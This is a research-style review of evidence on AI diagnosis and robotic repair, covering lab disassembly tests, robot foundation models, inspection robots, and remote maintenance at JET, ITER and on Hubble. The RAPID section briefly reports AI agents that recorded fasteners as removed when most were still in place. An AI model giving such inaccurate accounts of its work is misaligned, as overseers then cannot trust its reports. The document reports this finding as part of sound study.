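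### People working from AI instructions

The best way to measure the value of AI diagnosis would be to time technicians repairing the same broken machines with and without AI help. Such trials appear to be rare. The nearest equivalent is *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), in which people helped robots recover from failures by acting on written requests. The tasks included repairing hardware, retrieving an object and controlling a robot remotely.

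With 24 requests written by language models, experts succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (74 percent) and novices in 161 of 280 (58 percent). Novices did better with these requests than novices in a separate study did with requests written by people. They succeeded at hardware repair about 63 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in the other study, and their median time on a task that combined several kinds of maintenance was 60 seconds, compared with 125.

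These differences are only suggestive, because they come from two separate studies instead of one experiment that randomly assigned people to each kind of request. The times include failed attempts, so a shorter time might mean that someone gave up or made a mistake sooner. Jobs lasting a minute or two are also weak evidence about repairs such as replacing a motor. Even so, the results give some support to the idea that AI could guide less skilled people through repairs, which would ease a shortage of expert technicians but still require people to do the physical work. The gap of 16 percentage points between experts and novices shows that clear instructions do not fully replace experience.

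### Evidence that is inside the machine

Almost all these tests give the AI the sensor readings, the records or a description of the symptoms. A technician often has to open the machine to get the evidence, and better reasoning can save only part of that work.

In the example with three suspect parts, suppose an AI knew immediately which one was broken. The technician would still have to reach the part and confirm the fault, which would take

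$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 = 37 \text{ minutes}$$

on average. That is 17 minutes less than the best sequence of checks, a saving of just under a third, and the technician would still have to replace the part. The saving would be far greater for a long search like the one for the shorted dicorotron in Xerox's copier. The value of AI diagnosis therefore depends on how much of the search consists of thinking and running tests and how much consists of taking things apart.

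Manufacturers can make faults easier to diagnose. An extra temperature sensor in a gearbox could replace an inspection that requires draining the oil. Replaceable units also help, because the technician only has to find the faulty unit, not the faulty part inside it. Both changes would be easier to make in a new generation of robots than in a century-old paper mill.

For faults that leave a clear trace in sensor data or records, the physical fix now looks harder to automate than the diagnosis. AI agents can build a fault detector for an unfamiliar machine in half an hour, while Anthropic's ratings suggest that robots can do little general repair even in controlled settings. The main evidence against this view comes from *FactoryBench*, where models did poorly on robot-arm recordings and missed faults that changed the data only subtly. Those models were about a year old and mostly had to interpret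 the signals without writing software, so the result probably understates what current agents can do. Nobody has yet shown that these agents can match a good technician on the same faults.

Diagnosis remains difficult when a fault leaves no trace that the AI can read. Much of that difficulty is also physical, because somebody has to remove a cover, feel whether a bearing is loose, or swap a part to see if the symptom goes away. A robot that could do those things would improve diagnosis as well as carry out repairs.

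## Laboratory tests of robots on taking apart and refitting machines

Even after a correct diagnosis, someone has to remove the covers, unplug the connectors, fit the new part and put everything back. Experiments in which a robot does all of this appear to be rare. Most of the evidence comes from tests of single steps, such as removing screws or plugging in cables, and from recycling, where robots take old products apart without having to reassemble them.

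### Epoch AI's grades

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 review by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects published evidence on how well autonomous robots perform specific tasks and gives each task one of five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in a controlled setting. The top two grades are for pilot and production deployment.

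| Industrial task | Grade in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Warehouse robots with over 99% reliability |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | One-hour demonstration with about 95% accuracy |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Slow, and not shown with unfamiliar objects |
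| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Only easily reached sockets attempted |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

The PC task comes close to a repair, though none of these tasks is one. The robot has to connect at least three types of cable in a tight space with a poor view, and the computer must then boot. No robot had attempted the full task. In a related test, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag.

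Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for the slower speed. In 20 hours, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person matches the person's eight-hour shift, but one that is ten times slower does only two hours' worth of work. Slow repairs also cost more than slow warehouse work if a production line is stopped during the repair.

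They see the main bottleneck as transfer, which means coping with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. For example, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door with a key, but did not show it opening any other lock. A factory can often operate without transfer because it can arrange the workplace around the robot. A repair robot would need much more of it, unless it served a large fleet of identical machines.

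### Results since February 2026

The grade for furniture assembly is now too low. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot system to assemble three full-size IKEA products. In simulation, it completed a side table in 98 percent of attempts, a shelf in 85 percent and a chair in 56 percent. With real arms, it completed the chair in about 40 percent. Building the chair takes around 25 actions, which is much more than a fragment of the task, so "significant limits in lab" would now be a fairer grade.

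The limits are still severe. Magnets held the parts together instead of screws, and each part started within 3 centimetres of its expected position. Epoch AI's version of the task also requires a product the robot has not trained on. Robots did attempt screwing in a different experiment, *A3D* (2026), which reports success in 11 of 15 trials on real furniture.

Robots have also made progress on computers. In March 2026 the robot maker Sharpa posted a video, shared by Robotic Gizmos, of a humanoid robot fitting a graphics card, attaching screws and connecting the power supply. The post gave no success rate. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents devised and tested ways of training real robots, including one that seats a graphics card in a motherboard. TweakTown reports a 99 percent success rate on tasks like this. Neither result shows a robot threading several cables through a cramped case and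 producing a working computer, so Epoch AI's grade for that task still seems right.

General-purpose language models have also become much better at controlling robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that, in tests at Anthropic, models directly commanding a simulated arm's movements completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, even though the simulator paused while they computed. In November the robotics company XDOF published results from a test of 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times, on real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt in that test.

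Results depend heavily on the test. Robots' Last Exam is based on real jobs such as making coffee and bubble tea. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its physical manipulation section, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Why disassembly is not assembly in reverse

In one way, taking things apart is easier than putting them together. A robot has to line up a plug with its socket to insert it, but not to remove it. In *GaP* (2026), a robot inserted USB-C cables in 121 of 130 trials. To find each socket, it tried positions within a square centimetre while limiting how hard it pushed, which took about 30 seconds. To remove a cable, it only had to pull with a wiggling motion.

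Removal becomes harder as machines age. A new screw turns with a predictable force, but a rusty one may need far more, and its slot may have worn away. Snap-fits click together easily, but many are hard to release without breaking. The robot's owner may also lack drawings of the machine. *Digital twin and extended reality for teleoperation* (2025) reports that professional engineers spent 32 hours reverse engineering a single plug-in hybrid battery so that a robot could dismantle it.

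The best evidence on worn parts comes from a test on used air conditioners. Ishikura, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions*, built a two-armed system to open the outdoor units that reach a Japanese recycling plant. A camera finds the screws, and an impact driver with a spring-mounted bit removes them. The team tried the system on 120 units, of which it opened 72 and failed on 20. The researchers excluded the other 28 because their screws had seized or were hidden by mud or spider webs, or because the casing was bent or cracked.

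Ishikura and colleagues report a success rate of 78.3 percent, or 72 of 92 units, with rusty machines left out. The system opened 60 percent of all 120 units, which is below their target of 75 percent. At that target, they expected the plant to need half an operator instead of two to process 600 units a day. A repair shop could not leave out the rusty machines, since they may be the ones that most need repair.

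Each casing has about 20 screws, so small error rates add up quickly. If the robot removes each screw with probability *p* and the screws are independent, it removes all of them with probability

$$p^{20}$$

If each attempt is independent, a robot that succeeds on 95 percent of screws has only a 36 percent chance of succeeding on 20 in a row, compared with 96 percent if it succeeds on 99.8 percent of screws. The camera system found 99.8 percent of screws, but on a purpose-built test rig rather than on dirty casings.

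A test on an electric-car battery shows how much it helps a robot to know where the screws are. Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, had a robot unfasten the top cover of a full-size Hyundai battery in three ways and compared it with people doing the same job.

| Method | Fasteners removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches the robot each position by hand | 97% | 24 minutes |
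| Robot locates fasteners with a camera beforehand | 57% | 29 minutes |
| Robot also corrects its aim at each fastener | 83% | 36 minutes |
| People | 100% | 17 minutes |

The robot's failure rate rose from 3 percent to between 17 and 43 percent when it had to find the fasteners itself, although its hardware and the battery stayed the same. Factories avoid this problem by presenting identical parts in known positions. The battery was also in better condition than many machines in need of repair, because the researchers had already taken it apart and reassembled it.

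The robot got only one try at each fastener. If it could recognise a failure and try again with the same chance of success, its success rate would rise from 83 to 97 percent. Recognising failure can be difficult, however. Allen and colleagues also asked AI agents to remove the last five fasteners and update a record of what was left. In 11 of 30 trials in which the agents had to work out which robot commands to use, they recorded all five as removed when at most one had come out. When the researchers gave them a ready-made command for removing a fastener, all 30 trials succeeded.

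People needed 130 minutes of labour to dismantle the whole battery, including 98 minutes of unfastening. A robot that did all the unfastening would leave 32 minutes of human work, about a quarter of the total. People would still have to do tasks such as disconnecting the wiring and lifting out 32 modules.

*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested a real maintenance job from data centres that requires refitting as well as removal. A robot unplugs a fibre-optic connector, presses its end against a cleaning pad and plugs it back in. The best version of the system succeeded in 76 percent of 48 trials, compared with 36 percent for a version with a single camera. Both needed only about 100 human demonstrations of each step. But the researchers left every neighbouring socket empty because the two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among other cables. In a real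 rack, knocking a neighbouring cable loose could cause a new fault.

Screws pose a similar problem. *Modular Vacuum-Based Fixturing System for Adaptive Disassembly Workspace Integration* (2025) describes a robot that loosened and retightened the same screw up to ten times without realigning its screwdriver. Success rates averaged more than 60 percent when the robot pressed lightly and fell when it pressed harder, because the bit could no longer settle into a slot that was slightly off-centre.

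Robots have done better in some assembly tests than in disassembly tests. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports success rates above 99 percent for inserting cables and soldering them, in 150 trials per task. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, reached over 90 percent across five connector shapes. Other assembly results were no better than the best disassembly results. For example, *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports 67 successes in 80 trials (84 percent) with ribbon cables. These experiments used different robots and parts, so comparing their averages cannot show how much harder disassembly is. The comparison of methods on the Hyundai battery is more informative, and suggests that uncertainty about the machine causes much of the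 difficulty.

### Dismantling for recycling and for repair

Apple's recycling robot Daisy takes iPhones apart to recover their materials. The phones never have to work again, so the robot can break whatever is in its way, as long as it keeps the valuable materials separate. Ishikura and colleagues suggest drilling or milling the air conditioners that their system could not open, but note that the parts could not then be reused.

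*From CAD to POMDP* (2025) describes a planner that chooses between careful and destructive methods without knowing which screws have rusted in place. Unscrewing a lid is faster than milling it off if the screws are free. In a simplified version of the choice, a lid has *n* screws, each stuck with probability *q*. Unscrewing them takes time $t_u$ and milling takes $t_m$. If even one screw is stuck, the robot has wasted its time and has to mill anyway. Trying the screws first is then faster on average when

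$$t_u < (1-q)^n\, t_m$$

Suppose there are four screws, and unscrewing them all takes 40 seconds while milling takes 90. If 5 percent of screws are stuck, trying to unscrew them first takes 57 seconds on average. If 30 percent are stuck, it takes 108 seconds, so the robot should go straight to milling.

A recycler can mill the lid off if a screw sticks, so the lid is sure to come off in a couple of minutes. A repairer who needs the lid again cannot do this, and a stuck screw can hold up the job indefinitely. The difference is smaller if spare lids are cheap, since a repair robot could then cut off the old lid and fit a new one, though it would still have to keep metal chips out of the machine.

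Recycling isn't easy to automate either. *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* (2026) cites a review of 63 publications on battery disassembly, which found that varied pack designs and the danger of live cells make full automation difficult. The reviewers thought it most practical for people and robots to work together.

### Robot foundation models

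A robot foundation model learns from a large and varied dataset before being adapted to a particular task. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Others build on models that predict video or on data from simulated robots. Adapting a model usually involves further training on examples of the task, often recorded while a person controls the robot remotely.

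There is good evidence that the first stage, pretraining, helps. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a pretrained model matched or beat models trained on single tasks in nearly every case. Generalist, a robotics company, pretrained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data, mostly from devices worn by people as they worked with their hands. The company then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data. GEN-1's average success rate was 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for the company's previous model and 19 percent for a model with no pretraining.

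Such models could narrow the gap between repair and production by making it cheaper to teach a robot each job. Automating a rare repair is seldom worthwhile when teaching the robot costs thousands of dollars, but an hour of examples might cost much less. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 needs even fewer examples. DoNews's *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95 percent after five human demonstrations, but notes that the figure depends on the test conditions.

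These models can also recover when something unexpected happens. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's grip, the robot would put it down and pick it up again, wedge it against a slot or use its other hand. A repairer who does not know the machine's exact condition needs this flexibility. GEN-1 also folds a box in 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, so Epoch AI's range of 3 to 10 times slower than people may already be out of date for some tasks.

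Pretrained models still need training for specific tasks. The model Ma and colleagues started with completed none of the furniture until they trained it on examples of that furniture. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* found that large-scale pretraining gave a vision-language-action model little advantage at inserting cables. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that a different table, lighting or sock might make even an impressive robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data. But Holson has also underestimated robots. He set 15 household challenges, expecting the hardest to take a year or more, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

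A repair robot might combine a language model that chooses the next step with a faster model that carries it out. DoNews explains that a hand has to adjust its grip 20 to 100 times a second to stop an object slipping, while Claude Fable 5.2 updates its plan only once or twice a second. Berman and colleagues found that a pretrained robot model did worse with a language model supervising it than on its own. It lost most of its performance under older language models but kept most of it under the best recent ones. The best language models did help with tasks that the robot model could not do by itself, which would often include unfamiliar repairs.

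### Robots that repair robots

*Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes a robot that replaced part of its own body. The robot was a pyramid of bars that lengthen and shorten, joined at their ends by magnets. It had already attached itself to a spare bar when one of its bars, whose battery was low, contracted and let go. The robot then toppled over twice to get into position and fitted the spare after about three minutes. It could do this only on a slope that the researchers had prepared.

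This shows that suitable design can make self-repair fairly simple. Every bar was a replaceable unit, the magnets needed no tools, and a failing bar removed itself, so there was nothing to diagnose. The motors in an ordinary robot arm are replaceable units too, but somebody has to find the faulty one and unbolt it.

*Designing and Validating a Self-Aligning Tool Changer for Modular Reconfigurable Manipulation Robots* (2026) describes a test with a six-jointed arm, which is closer to an industrial arm. The arm exchanged the tool on its own end at a station mounted on the robot's back. The same movements could in principle replace a worn gripper. But the arm sagged under its own weight and slightly missed its planned position. A guide in the tool changer had to correct the error, and the exchange failed when the error was too large.

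Generalist's GEN-1 model serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row without help. Its success rate was 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for the company's previous model and 2 percent without pretraining. This is good evidence that robots can do routine upkeep on a familiar machine, but the test did not cover finding an unknown fault or opening a machine that has rusted shut.

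Robots can sometimes keep working when damaged. Rivière and Denain mention a control model from the company Skild AI that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs. Operators of a fleet with this ability could put off repairs and do several at once, though the robots would stay damaged until then.

None of these robots replaced a motor inside an industrial arm. Robots have done some of the steps separately, such as undoing bolts, but the chance of completing the whole job falls with each added step. A robot that succeeded at each of 25 steps 99 percent of the time would finish 78 percent of jobs unless it could correct its mistakes.

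### What demonstrations leave out

Researchers choose the task and usually set it up for the robot. In *eRLT* (2026), a robot plugs a ribbon cable into a computer motherboard, but each trial starts with the connector already in its gripper and the board fixed to the table. This setup is sensible for studying insertion, but in a repair, finding and grasping the loose cable might be harder than plugging it in.

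Somebody has to reset the equipment between trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists this as one reason why testing robots costs more than testing language models. *ENPIRE* partly avoided the problem because its robot could unplug the graphics card for the next attempt, according to *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*. Resetting also hides the damage that mistakes can do. After a failed trial, a researcher straightens the cable and starts again, but a robot that snaps a clip during a repair has created a second fault.

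It can be easy to miss that a robot had human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but Rivière and Denain note that people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations. Repairs would probably involve more such situations than cleaning does.

Reports of success rates often omit the details needed to judge them. Google DeepMind says that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics models picked car parts from bins with 96 percent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

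Even a long run of successes leaves room for doubt. If a robot succeeds *n* times without a failure, and the trials are independent, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be 1.5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300. A robot can easily fold 300 boxes, but a plant could not break the same robot arm 300 times to test a repair that it needs once a year. A manufacturer with thousands of identical arms could use old ones for practice. Simulation might also help. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how NVIDIA and its partners use it to train robots to align gears and connect cables. However, rust and worn threads are harder to simulate than new parts.

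Short tests also show little about how the repair robot itself will wear. Its gripper pads and cables deteriorate over months, and its cameras can drift out of alignment. The system for opening air conditioners must place its screwdriver to within 0.75 millimetres, so a small drift could stop it working until a person or another robot recalibrated it.

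## Repair robots in service

Unlike laboratory robots, robots in service have to deal with machines as they are, and someone has decided that the robots are worth paying for. Some only inspect machines, while others do routine servicing, swap units or repair parts in place.

### Inspection and servicing

Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot walk set routes through industrial plants, reading gauges and using thermal cameras to look for overheating equipment. Drones do similar work on chimneys, roofs and wind turbines. In Maintworld, Diego Galar describes the sensing part of inspection as largely solved, since robots can check equipment at night, in bad weather and without scaffolding. Deciding what to do about the readings is harder to automate. A technician can compare an odd vibration with past cases, but a robot needs explicit criteria for what counts as normal, worn or unacceptable.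 Galar thinks this is why many projects stall at collecting data and people still make the decisions.

Inspection robots have been able to make small interventions for years. Fraunhofer IPA's *Service Robots for Inspection and Maintenance* describes MIMROex, a mobile robot that the German research institute built for routine inspections on offshore oil and gas platforms. Its successor, which the institute showed at a trade fair in 2010, had a three-fingered gripper and could adjust setting wheels by itself, though turning a wheel in a known place is much simpler than repairing a leaking valve.

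*Meet Your Robotic Coworkers*, a survey by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers using 2018 figures, found that few inspection robots could do anything about the problems they spotted. One exception was a General Electric robot that climbs the inside of a boiler on magnetic rollers. An operator outside watches through its cameras and blasts dirt off the tubes with water jets. The plant no longer needs scaffolding for an inspector, but it still needs the operator, and setting up the robot takes time and labour.

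Eelume, an underwater robot shaped like a snake, does both inspection and repair in the same place, which makes the two easier to compare. It stays in a docking station on the seabed. It can repeat an inspection alone after a person has led it through several times, but a person controls it when it turns a valve or cleans a structure. ASME reports that hiring a ship with divers or remotely operated vehicles costs between 80,000 and 350,000 dollars a day. Avoiding ten days of ship hire a year would save at least 800,000 dollars, even if a person had to control every repair. The Norwegian energy company Equinor was still testing Eelume at the time of the report.

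### Repairs in place

Some robots repair equipment in place. Gas companies in the United States and Britain have used a robot called CISBOT to seal leaking joints in cast-iron mains while the gas is still flowing. A crew digs one hole and feeds the robot into the pipe. An operator at the surface steers it from joint to joint, and it drills into each one and injects sealant. Other companies use robots to repair wind-turbine blades, whose leading edges wear away in rain. Technicians on the ground control the robots, which hang on ropes, sand the damaged edge and apply filler and a new coating.

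Robots could also save work on jet engines, because reaching a damaged surface from outside can mean taking the engine apart. GE has developed small robots that enter an engine and grind rough spots smooth or spray a ceramic coating onto damaged parts. When ASME described the robots, GE was still developing these procedures and offered them only to certain customers. Rolls-Royce was working on insect-like robots weighing 1.5 grams, which would carry cameras but make no repairs. It hoped they would cut the time for an internal inspection from five hours to minutes.

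Gas mains and turbine blades suit repair robots because the same damage recurs, even though they are old or weathered and were not designed for robots. A cast-iron main has a joint every few metres, so a robot that can seal one joint can be used on thousands more, and the crew already knows what the repair will be. This is evidence that repetition can make up for some of what is unknown about an asset's condition.

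Robots that help with general repairs are much rarer. A European research project built a prototype two-armed robot on wheels, ARMAR-6, to assist technicians in a warehouse run by Ocado, a British online grocer. When a technician started to clean an overhead structure, the robot helped lower the guard plate and then passed up the spray and cloth, but the technician still did the maintenance. Technicians liked the robot better after working with it but found it slower than they had hoped.

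### Unit swaps

Battery exchange is the clearest case of large-scale automated swapping. The Chinese carmaker NIO runs more than 3,000 stations where machinery removes a car's battery from underneath and fits a charged one without anyone touching the car. In 2025 the robot maker UBTech showed its humanoid Walker S2 replacing its own battery. In both cases the old battery is empty rather than faulty.

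Data centres also look promising for repair robots, because disk drives and power supplies slide out of standard racks and software often reports which one has failed. But there appears to be little public evidence that robots routinely replace these parts. Cables are part of the problem. One fibre-cleaning robot, for example, needed every neighbouring socket to be empty.

### Why repair robots are scarcer

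Autonomous robots seem to be less common in repair than in inspection. Nobody appears to publish a count of robots by maintenance job, so this comparison rests on examples and on the judgement of people such as Galar. Most repair robots need an operator, but car batteries are an exception, with thousands of stations that swap them automatically.

The difficulty of repair only partly explains why robots do more inspection than repair. Suppose a plant inspects a machine for five minutes every day and spends five hours a year repairing it. Inspection takes about 30 hours a year, so even if robots were equally good at both jobs, inspection robots would have six times as much work. An inspection robot can also retake a bad photograph the next day, whereas a mistake during a repair may break the machine.

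Owners who cannot send a person in to do a repair, or can do so only at enormous expense, have much stronger reasons to use robots. Two of them have documented the results in detail.

### Remote maintenance at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment near Oxford that ran from 1983 to 2023, heated hydrogen gas to very high temperatures inside a ring-shaped vessel. Experiments with radioactive tritium in 1997 made the vessel so radioactive that anyone inside would have reached JET's annual radiation dose limit in about an hour. JET's scientists wanted a different divertor, the channel of tiles that removes impurities from the gas, so in 1998 engineers replaced it without entering the vessel.

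The team at the JET fusion reactor used Mascot, a two-armed robot on the end of a long jointed boom that reached in through a port. An operator in the control room moved a matching pair of arms and felt the forces on the robot's arms through them (Owen and Skilton, 2017, *Remote Handling at JET*). Rolfe (1999), in *Experiences from the First Ever Remote Handling Operations at JET*, reports that the team removed 144 modules and fitted 192 new ones. The job took 15 weeks, with the robot working 16 hours a day, six days a week.

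Rolfe compared the speed of remote work with work that people had done inside the vessel during earlier shutdowns.

| Job | Remote | By hand, one team |
|---|---|---|
| Installing divertor modules | 0.55 an hour | 0.38 an hour (earlier design) |
| Replacing small electrical sockets | 4 an hour | 8 an hour (estimate) |
| Inner-wall tiles | 2.1 an hour | 5 an hour |
| Inspecting the whole vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours |
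| Surveying the divertor in 3D | 23 hours | 20 hours (estimate) |

Three of the jobs took two to two and a half times as long remotely, while the survey took only slightly longer. The divertor modules went in faster, but they were a new design that may have been easier to install. JET normally used two teams for manual work. If two teams worked twice as fast as one, they would have handled ten wall tiles an hour, nearly five times the robot's rate.

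#### Ten jobs nobody had planned

The 38 planned tasks went smoothly. Removing the old modules meant undoing 480 bolts. The force needed was typically within 20 percent of the force used to tighten them, though one bolt needed 90 percent more. Some modules had partly fused to the structure underneath, so the operator had to twist them while a winch lifted them.

Ten more tasks came up after work had begun, and they are better evidence about repair. In one case, a divertor module was trapped by a waveguide, a metal channel for microwaves. A bolt holding the waveguide would not turn, even under nearly the force that might have broken it. Engineers spent three days preparing two levers, an inspection scope, a lamp and, as a last resort, a cutter. The scope showed that a bent bracket was straining the waveguide. Mascot pushed with a lever to relieve the strain, the bolt came out, and the shutdown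 lost only one day.

In another case, dust had fallen on two windows 1.75 metres below the divertor, and the only access was through a slot 12 millimetres wide. The team designed a vacuum nozzle 11 millimetres across, wrote and tested a procedure within nine days, and finished the cleaning in one shift.

Two new modules would not fit because sheet-metal parts that workers had shaped by hand in earlier shutdowns were in the way. Nobody could have predicted this from standard dimensions. Operators found the cause by holding the module in position at different angles and looking at what it touched. People made the final adjustments by hand, cutting away the excess after the team had brought the module out of the vessel in one case and the handling tool in the other. When a new module turned out to have a wiring mistake, Mascot removed it and its two neighbours, and people did the rewiring.

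All ten jobs succeeded. Rolfe credits a flexible robot and experienced operators, who could work much as if they were inside. The robot was dexterous enough for some awkward repairs in 1998, but people diagnosed the problems, invented the tools and decided how hard to push.

#### When the repair robot broke

Robots that repair machines also need repair. *Experience from Remote Handling Equipment Support during the JET Remote Tile Exchange* (Galbiati, Carter and colleagues, 1998) reports 108 faults in the handling equipment. Most were false alarms from electrical noise, which operators cleared within half an hour. Only two faults caused longer delays, and both were broken wires to a motor on the boom's camera arm.

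One of these breaks left the camera arm sticking out, so the boom could not leave the vessel. Operators used Mascot to push the arm back into place, which worked only because the arm's gearbox could turn backwards. Otherwise they would have had to send a second Mascot through another port and would have lost at least a week of the shutdown. Once the boom was out, technicians in pressurised suits and rubber gloves replaced the whole camera arm. Galbiati and colleagues credit replaceable units with making this possible in the short time allowed. The system thus still needed people to repair it, although it required a maintenance engineer only once a week on average.

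#### The labour behind the robot

Teleoperation protected people from radiation, but it did not save much labour. Each shift in 1998 had a boom operator, a Mascot operator and two engineers. Over 70 days at 16 hours a day, that comes to 4,480 person-hours in the control room, or about ten for each of the 450 components they handled. This excludes support engineers and the people who loaded parts.

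Preparation took far longer than the work itself. David, Loving and colleagues (2004) estimate in *Operational Experience Feedback in JET Remote Handling* that JET spent 120 person-years developing the first version of the equipment, 140 making it reliable and 100 preparing for the 1998 work. At 1,700 hours a year, those last 100 person-years come to 170,000 hours, or 38 for every hour in the control room. All 360 person-years come to about 612,000 hours.

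By 2013 the equipment had gone on to complete over 21,500 hours of work in the vessel, according to *Remote Handling Operator Training at JET* (Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas, 2013). The original investment thus came to about 28 hours of preparation for each hour of use, not counting later upgrades. The operators remained a bottleneck. Most people could learn to drive Mascot safely, but only about one trainee in three became good enough for advanced tasks, and reaching that level took up to two years. By 2013 each shift needed five operators, and JET trained 19 staff to cover the 2012 shutdown.

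Practice and better design made the work faster. Sykes, Collins and colleagues (2010), in *Design for High Productivity Remote Handling*, compared the removal of the same kind of wall tile in five shutdowns. The average time fell by 59 percent between 1998 and 2010, mostly after JET started using a second boom to bring parts and tools straight to Mascot. If the team grew from four people to five, the labour per tile fell by about half. People still controlled every operation, and much of the saving came from logistics.

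Even routine jobs kept going off plan, however. Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?*, studied videos of JET's three qualified operators installing 50 tiles. Extra checks, failed attempts and repeated steps took up 30 percent of the time, even though the tiles were new, had alignment pins and were going onto a structure that engineers had prepared for them. The longest delay, 28 minutes, involved a tile that needed only a small adjustment, which took a long time to identify. Moving the arms towards and away from the work took more than half the total time, and such movements might be easier to automate than working out why a tile will not sit properly.

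JET had automated some movement by then. The booms could repeat programmed paths after an operator had checked a simulation for collisions. But Owen and Skilton wrote in 2017 that the system could not yet operate fully autonomously. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA, 2024) reports that Mascot re-entered the vessel in 2024 for the first time in nearly a decade. It now has to help dismantle JET. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* (2024) gives the upgrade effort as more than 400,000 hours and the number of parts to remove as over 4,000, or roughly 100 hours of preparation per part. Nuclear Engineering International's *Learning from JET decommissioning* gives a count of 3,700 parts for the first phase.

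### ITER

ITER, a much larger fusion machine under construction in southern France, will depend on remote maintenance from the start of high-power operation. ITER's *Design Requirements and Guidelines Level 2* (2001) already set out how often engineers expected to replace major components and how long each replacement could take.

ITER's components are far heavier than JET's tiles. Metrology News' *Giving Fusion Robots Eyes and Touch* gives weights of up to 4 tonnes for the blocks that shield the vessel wall and 9 tonnes for sections of the divertor. A long robot arm bends under such a load, so its calculated position is wrong. ITER's engineers etch markers onto the steel with a laser, and in tests cameras use them to find the true position to within about 0.06 millimetres. Force sensors detect when a part touches something and help the arm release a heavy load without springing back.

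None of the remote handling systems described here has yet maintained a working reactor. Maintworld reports that a team in Finland demonstrated the remote handling of a divertor section on a test platform in January 2024. Enlit's *Ansaldo Nucleare delivers system for ITER fusion project* (2026) describes the first remote handling system that a manufacturer has completed and qualified for use on site. The system slides plugs weighing up to 48 tonnes into the vessel's ports. According to Fusion for Energy's *Europe's first remote handling tool is in ITER*, it passed a full rehearsal with a dummy load, but it is designed for assembling the reactor, not maintaining it. Manufacturers still have to build the maintenance versions, which must work in radiation.

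Swapping a unit also moves some of the repair elsewhere. ITER's *Remote handling* describes how one system will carry components to a shielded building for refurbishment, repair or replacement, and that building will need its own remote handling system. Replaceable units can get the reactor running again quickly, but total repair labour falls only if the unit is easier to mend in a workshop or cheap enough to replace.

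ITER has also needed a less predictable repair. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*, engineers had to take a large assembly out of the pit and remove its coils and thermal shield. They then had to measure the damaged component to work out where to add metal and where to machine it away. Nobody had designed the machine around this repair, but people could still reach the damaged component because the reactor had not started.

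### Hubble and the satellites after it

The Hubble Space Telescope was the first space observatory designed specifically for astronauts to service in orbit, according to NASA's *Astronaut Missions to Hubble*. It had handrails and modular parts. Soon after its launch in 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror had the wrong shape. On the first servicing mission in 1993, astronauts replaced one instrument with a unit containing corrective optics. The mission's five spacewalks took over 35 hours, according to *Fixing the Hubble Space Telescope*.

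By 2009 astronauts had made 23 spacewalks to Hubble totalling 166 hours, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Why did astronauts service the Hubble Space Telescope?* (2020). They replaced parts including solar arrays, gyroscopes and computers. NASA (2023) estimates that each astronaut trained and prepared for 10 to 16 hours for every hour of work on the telescope. Since they worked in pairs, the spacewalkers would have spent between 3,300 and 5,300 hours preparing, not counting the work of engineers and flight controllers or the launches.

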